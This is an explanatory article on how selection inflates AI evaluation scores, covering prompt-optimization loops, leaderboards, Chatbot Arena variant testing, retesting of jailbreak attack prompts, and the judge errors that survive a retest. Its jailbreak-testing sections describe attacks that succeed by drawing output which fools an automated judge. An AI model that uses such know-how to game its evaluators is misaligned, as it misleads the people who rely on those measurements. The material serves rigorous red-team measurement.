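Lock-in could also make a loop miss real improvements. In runs with 256 items, the share of rewrites that scored higher than the current instruction fell from 61% in the first round to 1.7% in rounds 11 to 20. On the 600 fresh items, the share that did better fell only from 50% to 16%. But nearly all the late improvements were smaller than 1.8 points, about one standard error on the fresh items, so many of them may not have been real.

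Using new test items in each round would keep an earlier lucky score from blocking later rewrites, but it would also give harmful rewrites another chance to score well by luck. If most rewrites are harmful, real accuracy could fall even as every accepted change is logged as a gain. Hu and Tang tried new items in one setting, with three runs, and the final accuracy gain was no higher. In the first pass of drug screening, earlier luck doesn't block later compounds, because each compound has to pass a common threshold rather than beat an earlier hit's lucky reading.

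### Two prompt optimizers

Hu and Tang found the same bias in two existing tools, GEPA and MIPROv2. GEPA has a model study a prompt's failures and write revisions. It keeps a growing pool of prompts and returns the one with the highest validation score. With 16 validation items and a budget of 2,250 evaluations, its validation scores overstated the gain by 26.5 points on TREC and 18.8 on Banking77. With 256 items, they understated the gain by 1.9 points on TREC and overstated it by 3.7 on Banking77.

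The prompts that GEPA found with 16 items were about as good as those it found with 256. On TREC, the real gains were 18.5 and 19.0 points. Scoring each prompt on fewer items let GEPA try many more prompts within the same budget, and its pool grew to 91 instead of 9. A small validation set can therefore be reasonable for searching even though its scores are useless for reporting. The GEPA paper reports its results on separate test sets.

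MIPROv2 writes all its candidate instructions, 16 in this experiment, before searching among them. With 16 validation items, it overstated the gain by 5.5 points on TREC and 6.6 on Banking77. The prompts it returned for Banking77 were 1.6 points worse than the starting prompt.

GEPA's larger pool explains only part of its larger bias. Going from 16 to 91 independent candidates raises the expected maximum, κ, only from about 1.8 to 2.5. GEPA's validation scores also influence which prompts it revises, so a prompt that scores well by luck can have more descendants and affect the rest of the search.

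### Leaderboards

Leaderboards usually have more test items than prompt searches, and most of them show less inflation. Xu and colleagues estimated it for 14 benchmarks by resampling the tasks and ranking the models again. The adjustment to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeded one point on seven benchmarks. These are some of them:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Top score | Estimated inflation (points) |
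|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 3.86 |
| Tau2, airline customer service | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 3.07 |
| Tau2, retail customer service | 114 | 7 | 84.2% | 2.20 |
| Tau2, telecom customer service | 114 | 7 | 98.2% | 0.18 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 0.90 |
| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 79.8% | 0.09 |

The retail and telecom benchmarks have the same number of tasks and models, but the estimate for retail is twelve times as large. In retail, five of the seven models are too close to separate. In telecom, one model is clearly ahead, and its score of 98% leaves little room for noise.

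Xu and colleagues checked the estimates by picking the leader on a random half of the tasks and scoring it on the other half. The two scores differed by an average of 2.38 points over the 14 benchmarks. That corresponds to about 1.7 points with all the tasks, by the square-root rule. The average adjustment was 1.3 points, so the adjustments may be somewhat too small. Other ways of resampling the tasks gave an adjustment of 1.1 to 1.2 points for SWE-bench Verified, instead of 0.9.

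Even 0.9 points is more than the typical gain when a model sets a new record. The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, and seven of the increases were smaller than 0.9. A 0.8-point increase means four more tasks solved out of 500. If the old and new leaders get different results on one task in ten, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 1.4 points, so a four-task lead is weak evidence that the new system is better.

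Those seven records could still reflect real improvements. The 0.9 points is an estimate for the leaders in early 2026, and earlier record scores were probably inflated too, so part of the error cancels when one record is subtracted from another. Several small increases can also add up to clear progress, even if each one is uncertain.

The ranking is less certain than it appears from the scores. In the resampled versions of SWE-bench Verified, the two tied leaders came first 30.5% and 29.0% of the time, and the third-placed system 26.4%. *The Leaderboard Lottery* reports a similar problem in data modelled on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Depending on the task, the top-ranked model was truly the best in only 0% to 58% of cases.

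### Why the inflation differs so much

The number of test items explains much of the difference. Among equally good candidates, going from 16 items to 256 should divide the inflation by four. When real differences (s) are much larger than the noise (e), the formula e² / √(s² + e²) × κ approaches e² / s × κ. Inflation is then inversely proportional to the number of items, so the same increase would divide it by sixteen. In Hu and Tang's four settings, it fell by factors of 4 to 13. The formula describes a single round of selection, so it is only a rough guide to a loop, but it shows why adding items can help more than the square-root rule suggests.

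The LiveBench leader, chosen from 81 models on 50 tasks, has less than half the inflation of the best of 100 prompts on 100 items. The number of items can't explain this gap, but a larger real spread in ability among the models probably explains much of it. Models from different developers and years differ widely in ability, so most of those on a leaderboard have no realistic chance of coming first by luck. On SWE-bench Verified, only 13 of the 173 systems are close enough to the top to be hard to tell apart. Prompts for the same model often have much more similar true accuracies.

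Shared errors reduce inflation on leaderboards and in loops, as they did for the fifty prompts tested on the same items. In the loops, though, they did not fully offset the effects of tiny test sets, repeated selection on the same items and rewrites that were mostly harmful. A developer can't judge the likely inflation from the number of candidates alone, since selecting from 173 systems on SWE-bench Verified produced far less inflation than selecting from four rewrites per round in a loop.

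### Testing many variants in private

Readers can't tell from a leaderboard's published scores how many other versions a developer tried first. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined this problem on Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a score for each AI model. A model with a 100-point lead over another is expected to win about 64% of the votes between them, and one with an 11-point lead just under 52%.

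Singh and colleagues found that some companies tested many unreleased variants and could choose which to publish. In early 2025, Meta tested 27 on the main leaderboard before releasing its Llama 4 models, or 43 counting the leaderboard for image tasks. Google tested 10. Singh and colleagues argue that this gave a few favoured companies an unfair advantage. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit variants if there was capacity. Both sides have an interest in the dispute, since most of the study's lead researchers worked at Cohere, which submits its own models.

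Singh and colleagues and LMArena also disagree about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated the choice among variants and reported inconsistent gains, about 100 points from testing 10 variants but only about 50 from testing 20. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena objects that the simulation mixes real differences between variants with luck. Finding a better variant is a legitimate benefit of testing, and only the luck makes its score too high. LMArena's own simulation put the bias at around 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

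The operator's figure is plausible. Against equally strong opponents, a score based on n votes has a standard error of about 347 / √n points, or 6.3 points with 3,000 votes. With that error, the top score among 50 equally good variants would be about 14 points too high on average.

Under the same model, both sides could be partly right. Suppose a developer tests 27 variants whose true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. Each variant gets about 1,000 votes, which gives its measured score a standard error of 11 points. The winner will score about 46 points above the average variant, of which about 35 are real and 11 are luck. A plot of the highest score would show the full 46 points, but the published score would be only 11 points too high.

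Singh and colleagues also submitted the same model to the real leaderboard twice under different names. It scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. LMArena correctly answers that the uncertainty ranges overlap, so the difference is within the expected noise. But selecting the higher score turns that noise into bias. With a standard error of about 11 points, publishing the higher of two scores for the same model inflates the reported score by 6 points on average, even though no single pair of scores looks unusual.

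In a second test, two versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097. That 38-point gap is about twice its standard error, so at least part of it is probably real. If so, the developer would be right to release the higher-scoring version, but should still expect its score to fall somewhat on fresh tasks.

Private testing may also help companies in a way unrelated to luck, by giving them more user prompts to train on. When Singh and colleagues trained models on different amounts of Arena data, the win rate on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objects that a language model, not human voters, judges Arena-Hard, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain on the Arena itself. Any gain on the Arena would persist in new votes on similar prompts, because the model would have become better at answering them.

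New votes reduce the inflation due to luck, and LMArena points out that the Arena keeps collecting them after a model's release. If more than 10 models had been tested in parallel, it also planned to mark a score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 fresh votes. But if the votes from private testing still count towards the score, the inflation shrinks gradually. With 3,000 old votes and 2,000 new ones, about 60% of it remains, so 11 points would fall only to about 7. A score based on the new votes alone would have none of this inflation.

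## Planning, running and reporting the retest

Fresh data removes inflation only if the evaluator decides beforehand what to retest, how many times, and what will count as a success. Anyone who makes those decisions after seeing the new results is selecting again. A sound retest follows this order:

1. Log every candidate, including the failures.
2. Freeze the shortlist.
3. Fix the success criterion and the judge.
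4. Choose what has to be fresh: the responses, the tasks or the model.
5. Choose how many candidates go forward and how many trials each one gets.
6. Run every planned trial.
7. Report the retest score with its interval, next to the screen score.

### Before collecting new data

The log should include candidates that the evaluator dropped after a few bad tries. To judge how lucky the winner probably was, readers need to know how many candidates competed and how widely their scores varied. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, similarly advises evaluators who refine a test in stages to record what they changed each time, why, and how it affected the results (*Best Practice*, 2026). It also warns that attempts to draw out a model's best performance can overfit.

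The evaluator freezes a shortlist by saving the exact text of each finalist, the model version, the sampling settings and any system prompt. If a finalist is an attack method that writes new prompts as it goes, the evaluator freezes the method and its budget instead. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, treats an adaptive attack with several passes as a single trial, because the passes are not independent attacks.

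The number of trials also belongs in the plan, because luck can inflate the result again if a tester stops as soon as the rate looks good. Hu and Tang listed every departure from their written plan for the main study. In a follow-up, they added four runs per setting after seeing the results of the first four, and reported the two batches separately so that readers could judge the planned runs alone.

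The success criterion can affect the measured success rate more than the attack does. When Nguyen and colleagues tested unaltered requests, a model judge found a success on half of them, a program that looked only for refusal phrases counted a success on every one, and the researchers' own informal reading put the figure at 42%. A tester who screened with the phrase check and retested with the model judge could therefore see the success rate halve even if luck had played no part. The toxin screen had the same problem, because Lewis and colleagues doubled the dose for the retest.

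A fixed criterion can still be wrong, so NAAIMES recommends checking automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. An evaluator should do this before the retest starts.

### What has to be fresh

Each level of freshness supports a different claim.

| What is new | Claim that the retest supports | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Responses to the same requests or tasks | The candidate succeeds at this rate on these requests or tasks | Whether they happened to suit the candidate |
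| Requests or tasks from the same source | The candidate succeeds at this rate on requests or tasks of this kind | Whether the source resembles real use |
| The model version | The candidate succeeds at this rate on the new version | Whether a drop came from luck or from the change of model |

New responses are worth collecting even when the model is supposed to give the same answer every time. Hu and Tang always had the model choose its most likely next word, but small differences in how servers grouped the computations changed some answers. Between two runs of the same instruction, up to 9.8% of the school math problems switched between right and wrong, and the instruction's accuracy ranged from 61.0% to 64.3%.

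A retest meant to support a claim about tasks in general needs new tasks, and its uncertainty interval has to account for the choice of tasks. NIST's *New Report* illustrates this with GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Some pairs of models differ significantly in accuracy on those questions but not in estimated accuracy on similar ones.

Tasks with different identification numbers can have the same text, so it is worth comparing the texts themselves. Hu and Tang used identification numbers to keep their 600 test items separate from the pool used for selection, then found that 12 question texts in one test set also appeared in that pool. The overlap affected at most two test items in any run, and removing all 12 hardly changed the results. Duplicates could distort the results more in a smaller or more repetitive collection.

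Some evaluators test models on datasets that developers cannot access. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes one such program, announced in July 2026. This prevents developers from training their models on the answers, but a developer who submitted twenty versions and published the best score would still benefit from luck.

Retesting on a new model version can show, for example, whether an attack still works after a safety update. If the old version is still available, the tester should rerun the attack on both versions to separate luck from the effect of the update.

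### How many candidates to retest

Drug screeners can use economics to decide how many hits to retest. In *An economic framework to prioritize confirmatory tests after a high-throughput screen*, Swamidass, Bittker and colleagues (2010) argue against setting this number by a purely statistical rule, such as a fixed share of false discoveries, because such rules leave out the cost of a test and the value of a discovery. They propose working down the list of hits until the *marginal cost of discovery*, the expected cost of finding one more active compound, exceeds the value of that discovery. Using this strategy, they found 157 active compounds that at least one real screen had wrongly labelled inactive.

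The rule also applies to the example of 200 attack prompts, each tried ten times, with true rates that follow a Beta(1,9) distribution. Suppose the tester wants to find prompts with a true rate of at least 30%, and a retest costs $30 in computing and checking.

| Successes in ten tries | Expected number of prompts | Chance that the true rate is at least 30% | Cost per such prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
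| 7 or more | 0.5 | 84% | $36 |
| 6 | 1.1 | 67% | $45 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 47% | $63 |
| 4 | 6.5 | 28% | $106 |
| 3 | 13.9 | 13% | $225 |
| 2 | 27.9 | 5% | $649 |

If each prompt with a true rate of at least 30% is worth $150 to the tester, the retest should include every prompt with four or more successes, which is about eleven prompts. On average, about four of the eleven will have a true rate that high. The full set of 200 contains about eight, so the retest will miss about half of them. Including the prompts with three successes would find about two more but would more than double the number of retests.

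A tester who doesn't know the distribution can start with the highest scores and retest in batches. When the cost per useful prompt in the latest batch rises above $150, the tester should probably stop. The first batches should not be too small, because one lucky or unlucky result could end the search at the wrong point.

### More candidates or more tries

The tester also had to decide how to divide the original budget of 2,000 tries. We can use the same distribution of true rates to calculate what other divisions would have produced on average.

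| Prompts | Tries each | Winner's screen score | Winner's true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 5 | 81% | 34% |
| 200 | 10 | 63% | 36% |
| 100 | 20 | 51% | 37% |
| 50 | 40 | 42% | 36% |
| 20 | 100 | 33% | 31% |

The first four designs find almost equally good prompts, although their screen scores differ by nearly 40 points. Testing only 20 prompts gives a far more accurate score but a worse winner, because the best of 20 is usually not as good as the best of 100. A tester who plans to retest can therefore choose the screen design that finds the best candidate and use the retest to measure it accurately.

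The best way to divide a fixed number of evaluations between prompts and test items depends on how much the candidates differ. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* found that nearly all the evaluations should go to test items on tasks where accuracy was already near its ceiling. On a task with more room for improvement, trying more prompts remained worthwhile.

### How many trials each finalist needs

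Suppose the tester retests the prompt that succeeded six times out of ten. Its expected rate was 35%, and suppose it succeeds in exactly 35 of 100 fresh tries. *Cortex* uses a standard formula for the interval around a success rate, the Wilson interval. The ends of the interval are the two values of p that solve

(observed rate − p)² = z² × p × (1 − p) / N

where N is the number of tries and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 35 successes in 100 tries, it runs from about 26% to 45%. The original 60% lies well outside. Because the tester chose this prompt before the new tries began, the interval doesn't have the selection problem that affected the first score.

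Precision improves slowly, because halving the interval's width takes about four times as many tries. With 140 successes in 400 tries, the interval would run from about 30% to 40%. The formula also works when nothing succeeds. After 0 successes in 100 tries, the upper end is 3.7%, and a success rate that high would still be a serious risk if an attacker can try thousands of times.

These figures assume independent tries with a common success rate. That is reasonable for fresh responses to one request, but when a test covers several requests, outcomes on the same request tend to be alike because some requests are easier than others. Suppose the tester makes five tries on each of 20 requests, and outcomes on the same request have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the estimated success rate is then 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3 times as large, so the 100 tries give only as much information as about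 33 independent ones. With 35 successes, the interval widens to 21–52%.

For a claim about new requests, one try on each of 100 requests is therefore better than five tries on each of 20. When new requests are scarce, extra tries on each one still help somewhat. NIST makes the same point about benchmark questions and adds that a statistical model of question difficulty can narrow the interval further if its additional assumptions hold.

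When requests get different numbers of tries, the success rate across all tries can differ from the average rate per request. If one request gets 90 tries with 45 successes and another gets 10 tries with none, 45% of all tries succeeded, but the average rate per request is 25%. *Cortex* reports both rates because they measure different things. Giving each request the same number of tries makes the two rates equal.

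Picking the best finalist by its retest score brings back some of the inflation. Suppose five prompts all have a true rate of 35% and the tester retests each one 100 times. Each retest score has a standard error of 4.8 percentage points, and the highest of five independent scores is on average 1.16 standard errors above the true rate. A tester who reports only the best prompt will therefore overstate its rate by 5 to 6 points on average. Publishing all five results avoids this. If the tester needs a single figure for the best prompt, they should run that prompt another 100 times and report the rate from those runs alone.

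### A better report or a better choice

Retesting only the winner gives an accurate estimate of its success rate but cannot show whether another candidate is better. For example, the prompt with six successes might turn out to work 35% of the time, while a prompt with five successes that was not retested works 45% of the time.

Retesting several finalists can improve the choice. In the example with 200 prompts, picking the top scorer after ten tries per prompt yields an expected true rate of 36%. If the tester instead retests the roughly eleven prompts with at least four successes 100 times each and picks the best, the expected true rate rises to about 45%. The chosen prompt's retest score will average about 48%, which is still about three points too high, so the tester would need a final test to report the prompt's rate.

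The improvement is large because the prompts differ widely and the retest is ten times the size of the screen. Hu and Tang tested a confirmation step under much worse conditions, in loops that repeatedly rewrite an instruction. Their *select-then-confirm* rule chose the best rewrite on 8 of the 16 selection items and accepted it only if it also beat the current instruction on the other 8.

Select-then-confirm did not produce better final instructions than the simpler rule of accepting any rewrite that scored higher on all 16 items. Over 32 pairs of runs, it ended 1.6 points lower on average, with a standard error of 1.2 points, so the two rules may be equally good on average. When the larger model sorted questions into types, select-then-confirm did worse in all eight pairs, by 6.4 points on average.

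The confirmation step did block harmful rewrites. Over the four settings, the simpler rule accepted 69 rewrites, of which 19 lowered accuracy on the held-out items. Select-then-confirm accepted 31, of which 5 lowered accuracy. But it also accepted fewer of the rewrites that did no harm, 26 compared with 50. With eight items in each half, many real improvements don't show up in both.

It also did not make the loop's final score trustworthy. Both halves came from the same 16 items in every round, so the confirming items soon stopped being fresh. The final scores were still 10 to 18 points too high, compared with 13 to 20 under the simpler rule.

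### Auditing a loop with 64 unused items

Hu and Tang had more success with an audit that did not influence the loop. They scored the starting instruction and the current instruction on 64 items that the loop had never used, and took the difference as the gain. This needs 128 evaluations, a tenth of the 1,280 that a loop with 16 selection items uses to score its rewrites.

In loops with 16 selection items, the estimated gains were 10.8 points too high on average. The audit removed this bias, but individual estimates were still too high or too low. The following root-mean-square errors show the typical size of these errors.

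| Estimate of the gain | Error with 16 selection items (points) | Error with 256 selection items (points) |
|---|---|---|
| The loop's own scores | 15.5 | 4.7 |
| Audit on 16 unused items | 10.7 | 12.3 |
| Audit on 64 unused items | 5.7 | 6.7 |
| Audit on 128 unused items | 4.4 | 5.1 |

An error of about 6 points is roughly as large as the average true gain in the loops with 16 items, which was 6.2 points. A single audit of this size can therefore detect a greatly inflated score but can't confirm that a small improvement is real. Hu and Tang estimate that measuring gains of a few points would take a few hundred unused items.

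The last column shows a case where fresh data is less accurate. With 256 selection items, the loop's own scores overstated the gain by only 1.8 points on average, and their total error was smaller than that of an audit on 64 or 128 items. For a single run, a slightly biased estimate from a large set can be closer to the truth than an unbiased one from a small set. For an average over many runs, the audit is still the better choice, because averaging cancels random errors but doesn't remove the bias.

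### Repeated splits when items are scarce

A developer with a few hundred items may be reluctant to use half for choosing a prompt and half for testing it. One split wastes data, and its result depends on which items end up in which half. Zhang and colleagues address this with SIREN, a procedure that splits the items many times. In their experiments it worked as follows:

1. The developer finishes searching for prompts and freezes a shortlist.
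2. The developer takes a pool of items that the search did not use and randomly divides it into a scoring half and a held-out half.
3. Each prompt's score on the scoring half determines its weight, with higher scores earning more weight.
4. The developer applies these weights to the prompts' scores on the held-out half and records the weighted average.
5. The developer repeats the split ten times and averages the ten results.
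6. To get a confidence interval, a computer gives the items random weights 2,000 times and records how much the estimate moves.

Each split uses separate items to set the weights and to measure the result, but over ten splits most items serve both purposes. The interval accounts for this overlap by including each item's effect on both the choice of weights and the held-out scores. The procedure does not require another prompt search.

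Zhang and colleagues use gradual weights instead of picking one winner because a tiny change in the scores can switch the winner when two prompts are nearly tied. In simulations of near ties, their 95% intervals contained the right value between 93.7% and 96.0% of the time with gradual weights, but only 89.8% with a single winner.

The weights also change what the procedure measures. They were nearly equal in these experiments, so the result is close to a plain average of the shortlist. Zhang and colleagues also compared each method with fresh data for the quantity it was designed to estimate. The average error was 0.24 points for SIREN and 0.22 for simply reporting the winner's score. Both were right about whether tuning had helped in 165 of 176 cases. Much of SIREN's apparent advantage in the main comparison therefore comes from measuring every method against a weighted average.

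SIREN estimates how well a shortlist will perform under a stated rule for choosing among its prompts. A developer who will deploy one particular prompt needs that prompt's own rate, which a single test on untouched items estimates more directly. SIREN's intervals are also calculated for a fixed shortlist, so they don't show how much the result would vary if the developer ran the whole search again.

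### Combining the screen and the retest

Discarding the screen data after a retest makes the estimate slightly less precise, but it keeps the screen's inflation out of the result. For the attack prompt, combining the two sets of tries gives 41 successes in 110, or 37%. The ten original tries make up one eleventh of that total, and their success rate was inflated by 25 points, so including them raises the combined rate by about 2 points.

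The bias is worse when the screen is large. In genetics, where the first scan often includes thousands of people, Palmer and Pe'er note that combining the scan with its replication detects more true associations, but the scan still biases their estimated effects.

Bowden and Dudbridge (2009), in *Unbiased estimation of odds ratios*, show how to combine the two stages without this bias. Let X be the winner's screen score, R the runner-up's screen score and Y the winner's retest score. Let e₁ and e₂ be the standard errors of the screen and the retest. The ordinary combined score gives more weight to the more precise stage:

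P = (e₂² × X + e₁² × Y) / (e₁² + e₂²)

For a top-ranked candidate, when all the screen scores have the same standard error, the unbiased estimate is

P − e₂² / √(e₁² + e₂²) × φ(w) / Φ(w), where w = √(e₁² + e₂²) / e₁² × (P − R)

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve at w, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of w. The correction is large when the winner barely beat the runner-up and the retest suggests it did so by luck. It is close to zero when the winner would have come first without luck.

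In the example with fifty prompts, suppose the winner scored 80% on its original 100 items, the runner-up scored 78%, and the winner then scored 71% on 100 new items. The ordinary combined score is 75.5%, and the unbiased estimate is 71.1%, almost the same as the retest alone. If the runner-up had scored only 60%, the correction would be negligible and the unbiased estimate would also be 75.5%.

Bowden and Dudbridge found a similar correction in real data on Crohn's disease. They measured each DNA variant's effect as an odds ratio, where 1 means no association. The top-ranked variant had an odds ratio of 1.55 in the scan and 1.16 in the replication. Combining the two results in the ordinary way gives 1.39, but the unbiased estimate is 1.16, because the replication suggests that it took a lot of luck for the variant to rank first.

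In their simulations, the combined estimate always had a smaller error than the retest alone, and the improvement was greatest when the retest was much smaller than the screen. But the combined estimate was sometimes less accurate than the ordinary combination, because removing the bias made it more variable. The formula also assumes independent errors, an assumption that fails when candidates answer the same test questions. Robertson, Prevost and Bowden (2016), in *Accounting for selection and correlation*, extend the method to candidates with known correlations.

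Pooling helps little in most jailbreak screens because ten tries in the screen add almost no information to 100 in the retest. Leaving them out also makes the result easier to explain. Pooling is more useful when each candidate has already answered hundreds of costly questions and the developer can run only a small retest.

### What to publish

A report on the attack prompt could read as follows:

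> The team wrote 200 prompts meant to get a harmful answer to one request. It sent each prompt ten times to a named version of the model at temperature 1. The best prompt succeeded six times. The team then froze the prompt, the model settings and the judge, and planned 100 new tries. The prompt succeeded in 35% of them (95% interval: 26% to 45%). A second person read all 100 answers and agreed with the judge on 96. These results apply to this request and this model version. The team did not retest the other 199 prompts, but has published their results from the first round.

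The team reports the retest score, 35%, as the headline figure. It also reports the original six successes in ten tries, so readers can see why it chose this prompt and how much the first score was inflated. If the team had retested five finalists, it would list all five results.

The report should give the retest scores as well as the number of candidates that passed, as in drug screening. In the toxin screen, the compounds that Lewis and colleagues confirmed gave readings from 4% to 84% of the control level, and the team notes that many of these effects may be too weak to matter biologically.

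Hu and Tang recommend that, for systems that improve themselves, a held-out score and its standard error be published next to the score used for selection. They also cite an audit of 41 papers on self-improving agents. According to the audit's title, most of those papers fail two or more "evaluation traps".

Official guidance is still developing and mostly covers capability tests. NIST sought comments until March 2026 on a draft guide, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's ISED, proposes disclosure principles for developers, government agencies and independent evaluators. NAAIMES advises evaluators to balance the number of test items and trials against their budget, but its guidance expressly leaves out red teaming and the interpretation of results, so it offers little help with retesting a jailbreak.

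Some government evaluators have taken part in retests of winning attacks. The British and American institutes were partners in the prompt injection competition described earlier. Its organizers reran selected attacks, but only once per model.

Developers publish safety results in *system cards*, documents that accompany a new model. When a system card gives a success rate for the strongest attack found, readers need to know how many attacks the developer tested and how many times it retried the strongest one after choosing it. If it never retried that attack, the rate is a screen score, which comes from the same tries used to choose the attack.

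## Errors that survive a retest

A retest on fresh data corrects for luck but repeats any mistake built into the measurement. Averaging many replicates shrinks *random error*, which differs from one measurement to the next, but doesn't remove *systematic error*, which is the same each time. In drug screening, for example, some compounds can look active in every well because they glow, clump into particles that trap proteins, or react with the chemicals in the assay.

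The search for compounds that raise p27 produced a false positive that survived the retest. The assay marked p27 with fluorescent antibodies, and a microscope counted the cells whose nuclei glowed. A compound that glows by itself can raise that count without affecting p27, and several red dyes that bind to DNA had very high Z scores for this reason. Rico-Bautista and colleagues checked the microscope images of their first 249 positives and removed seven obvious false positives and 45 with poor staining. They didn't catch pyrvinium pamoate until after the retest, when a counter-screen showed that it was fluorescent. Repeating the original assay would probably have kept giving the same false result.

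A second test is only useful if it doesn't share the weakness of the first. The team also used immunoblotting, an orthogonal assay that measures the total p27 extracted from the cells. Several compounds raised p27 in this test too, though generally by less. In another test, on cells containing a different protein with a fluorescent tag, a few compounds roughly doubled the number of glowing cells. Immunoblotting couldn't confirm the effect, and the researchers concluded that the compounds' own fluorescence had probably caused it.

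The earlier model of screen scores needs one more term to cover such cases:

score = true rate + systematic error + random error

Suppose candidates' true rates vary with standard deviation s, their systematic errors with standard deviation b, and their random errors with standard deviation e, and that the three are unrelated. Then the share of a winner's lead over the average that will recur on a retest is (s² + b²) / (s² + b² + e²), but the real share is only s² / (s² + b² + e²). If s, b and e are equal, a candidate that leads the average by 15 points will lead by about 10 on a retest, and its real lead will be about 5. More trials reduce e but not b.

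### How judge errors change a success rate

In a jailbreak test, the judge is the most likely source of systematic error. Let α be an attack's true rate, here counting only the successes that a judge without errors would accept. The judge's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes it accepts, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures it accepts. Then

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

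False positives matter most when real successes are rare, as active compounds are in a drug screen. If the true success rate is 1%, the true positive rate is 90% and the false positive rate is 5%, the expected measured attack success rate is 5.9%, and only about 15% of the reported successes are real.

A judge can be equally accurate on two systems and still produce different success rates for them. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, both systems have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each. If the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% on the first system, but 76% and 16% on the second, the expected ASR is 60% for the first and 46% for the second. A larger test would only make this false difference look more certain.

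Each additional attempt is another chance for a false positive. If the judge wrongly counts 1% of failed attempts as successes, a model that never gave a harmful answer would have an ASR@100 of 63%. With 10,000 attempts per request, an FPR of one in 10,000 would have the same effect. These figures assume that the mistakes are independent and equally likely for every request. If the mistakes are concentrated on a few requests, fewer requests will have a false success.

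This is why Hughes and colleagues checked flagged answers by hand. The recurring false positives were answers that merely restated the request, were too short to be useful, or tried to decode the scrambled text instead of complying with it. The researchers added filters for these patterns, such as a minimum length of 50 words.

Human review removed the false successes but introduced a smaller error that understated the success rate. The search stopped at the first answer that the judge flagged and the filters let through. If a reviewer later rejected that answer, the attack counted as a failure on that request, although further attempts might have succeeded. For Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, this made the success rate level off at high numbers of attempts. Hughes and colleagues warn that this plateau wrongly suggests the attack had reached its limit.

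### Why selection favours candidates that fool the judge

The highest-scoring candidate has probably benefited from the judge's mistakes as well as from luck. Suppose 200 attack prompts each have a true success rate of 5%, and the judge recognizes every real success. For 190 of the prompts, it also marks 2% of failures as successes. The other ten tend to draw confident nonsense that resembles a harmful answer, and the judge marks 40% of their failures as successes. The expected ASR is 5% + 40% × 95% = 43% for these ten prompts and about 7% for the rest.

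If the tester tries each prompt ten times, the winner will almost always be one of those ten prompts, typically with six or seven successes. A retest of 100 fresh tries with the same judge will lower its score to about 43%. This removes the effect of luck, but the score is still 38 points too high.

A tester who knows the judge's error rates can solve the formula for the true rate:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

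But the judge's error rates must be measured on the winner's own outputs. In this example, the judge's average FPR over all 200 prompts is 3.9%, which would correct the winner's 43% only to 41%. The average is too low for the winner because the tester has selected a prompt on which the judge is unusually unreliable.

Judges' mistakes do vary with the target model and the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges, one using fixed rules and one using GPT-4, often classified a particular kind of safe answer from Claude 2.1 as harmful but rarely made this mistake with other models. They also cite evidence that made-up or irrelevant answers can trigger false positives. Attacks that confuse a model with strings of gibberish may produce more such answers and so get a higher attack success rate. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025)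 lists biases specific to a model or an attack, and a lack of manual checking, among the common problems with judges. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each target model and jailbreak method.

### Trying again until the checker accepts

The same problem limits systems that generate answers until one passes a check. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied it in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* with HumanEval, a set of programming problems. They used the original tests to accept or reject programs, then used a much larger set of tests, HumanEval+, to find out which accepted programs were correct.

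More attempts raise the chance that some program will pass, but they don't make a passing program more likely to be correct. Some weaker models would have been less accurate with unlimited attempts than GPT-4o was with one. When wrong programs carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten, because problems that take many attempts tend to be hard, and false passes are more common on hard problems. Stroebl and colleagues point out that they would have seen none of this if they had used the original tests for both selection and grading.

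Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a formula for the limit. If a model solves a task with probability p per attempt, and the system submits a random accepted answer, then with unlimited attempts

chance that the submitted answer is correct = TPR × p / (TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p))

This is the earlier formula for the share of hits that are truly active, with p replacing the share of active compounds. With a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5%, the limit is 83% for a task the model solves on 20% of attempts, but only 28% for one it solves on 2%.

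Asking more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar analysed the verdicts of eight language-model judges on 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems. A third of these answers were accepted by at least six judges, compared with about 15% if the judges had erred independently at their average rate. Replacing one judge call with a majority vote over nine calls raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, and of correct ones from 93.1% to 95.5%. But on the science questions in GPQA, the same change lowered the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and, with 64 candidate answers per question, raised the share of questions answered correctly by 4.8 percentage points.

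Wrong answers from better models can be harder to detect. Iyengar found that the original HumanEval tests accepted 1.5% of wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues found that *accepted* programs were wrong more often when they came from weak models. Both findings can be true because weak models write many more wrong programs. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and the tests accept 31% of its errors, about 3% of its accepted programs are wrong. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and the tests accept 1.5% of its errors, about 12% of its accepted programs are wrong. Both calculations assume that the tests accept all correct programs.

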